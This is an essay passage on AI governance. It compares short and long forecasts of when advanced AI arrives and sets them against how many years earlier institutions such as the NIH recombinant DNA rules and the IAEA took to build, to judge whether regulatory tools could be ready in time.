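The value of each forecast depends on how soon very capable AI arrives, because political institutions take years to build. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all of the forecasters think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

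More sceptical forecasters expect to wait decades. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting events, said 2047. The institute polled them in April and May, before the Hugging Face breach. Forecasters who expect a shorter wait were predicting a different milestone, when AI takes over AI research. AI could reach that milestone long before it could replace every lawyer and manager, so both groups could be right, but the earlier milestone matters more for loss of control.

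The table applies the speed of some earlier institutions to the tools that the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories requested in July 2026.

| Institution | Starting point | Years taken | Equivalent date for pacing tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH rules on recombinant DNA | Call for a moratorium, 1974 | 2 | 2028 |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Villach conference, 1985 | 3 | 2029 |
| EU duties for makers of general-purpose AI | Commission's proposal, 2021 | 4 | 2030 |
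| International Atomic Energy Agency | Franck Report, 1945 | 12 | 2038 |

The starting point is partly arbitrary, and governments can act faster in an emergency. But every date in the last column is too late if the AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027 is right, and early enough if the superforecasters' forecast of 2047 is right.

Short timelines make the third forecast, in which the state absorbs safety, much more likely. A government with only a year has to use powers it already has, such as export controls, and companies have to rely on voluntary pauses. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so most of the important decisions would fall to a president who has refused to slow down. Public attention would barely have time for another of Downs's cycles. With long timelines, there could be several cycles, and Americans would elect a president five times before 2047, leaving time to correct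 early mistakes through elections, courts and treaties.

Belief in short timelines also affects politics, whether or not it is correct. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" cited the prospect of automated research as a reason to prepare for a slowdown. A government could respond to the same forecast by hurrying, since a rival might automate research first. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

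Preparing early would have downsides even if no one ever used the tools. A system that can verify and limit AI training everywhere could help governments control who is allowed to use AI, and some critics of "Pacing the Frontier" fear international tyranny. Those dangers are a reason to set legal limits on such a system before an emergency. A government that waits for forecasters to agree may have to create both the system and its limits within weeks.
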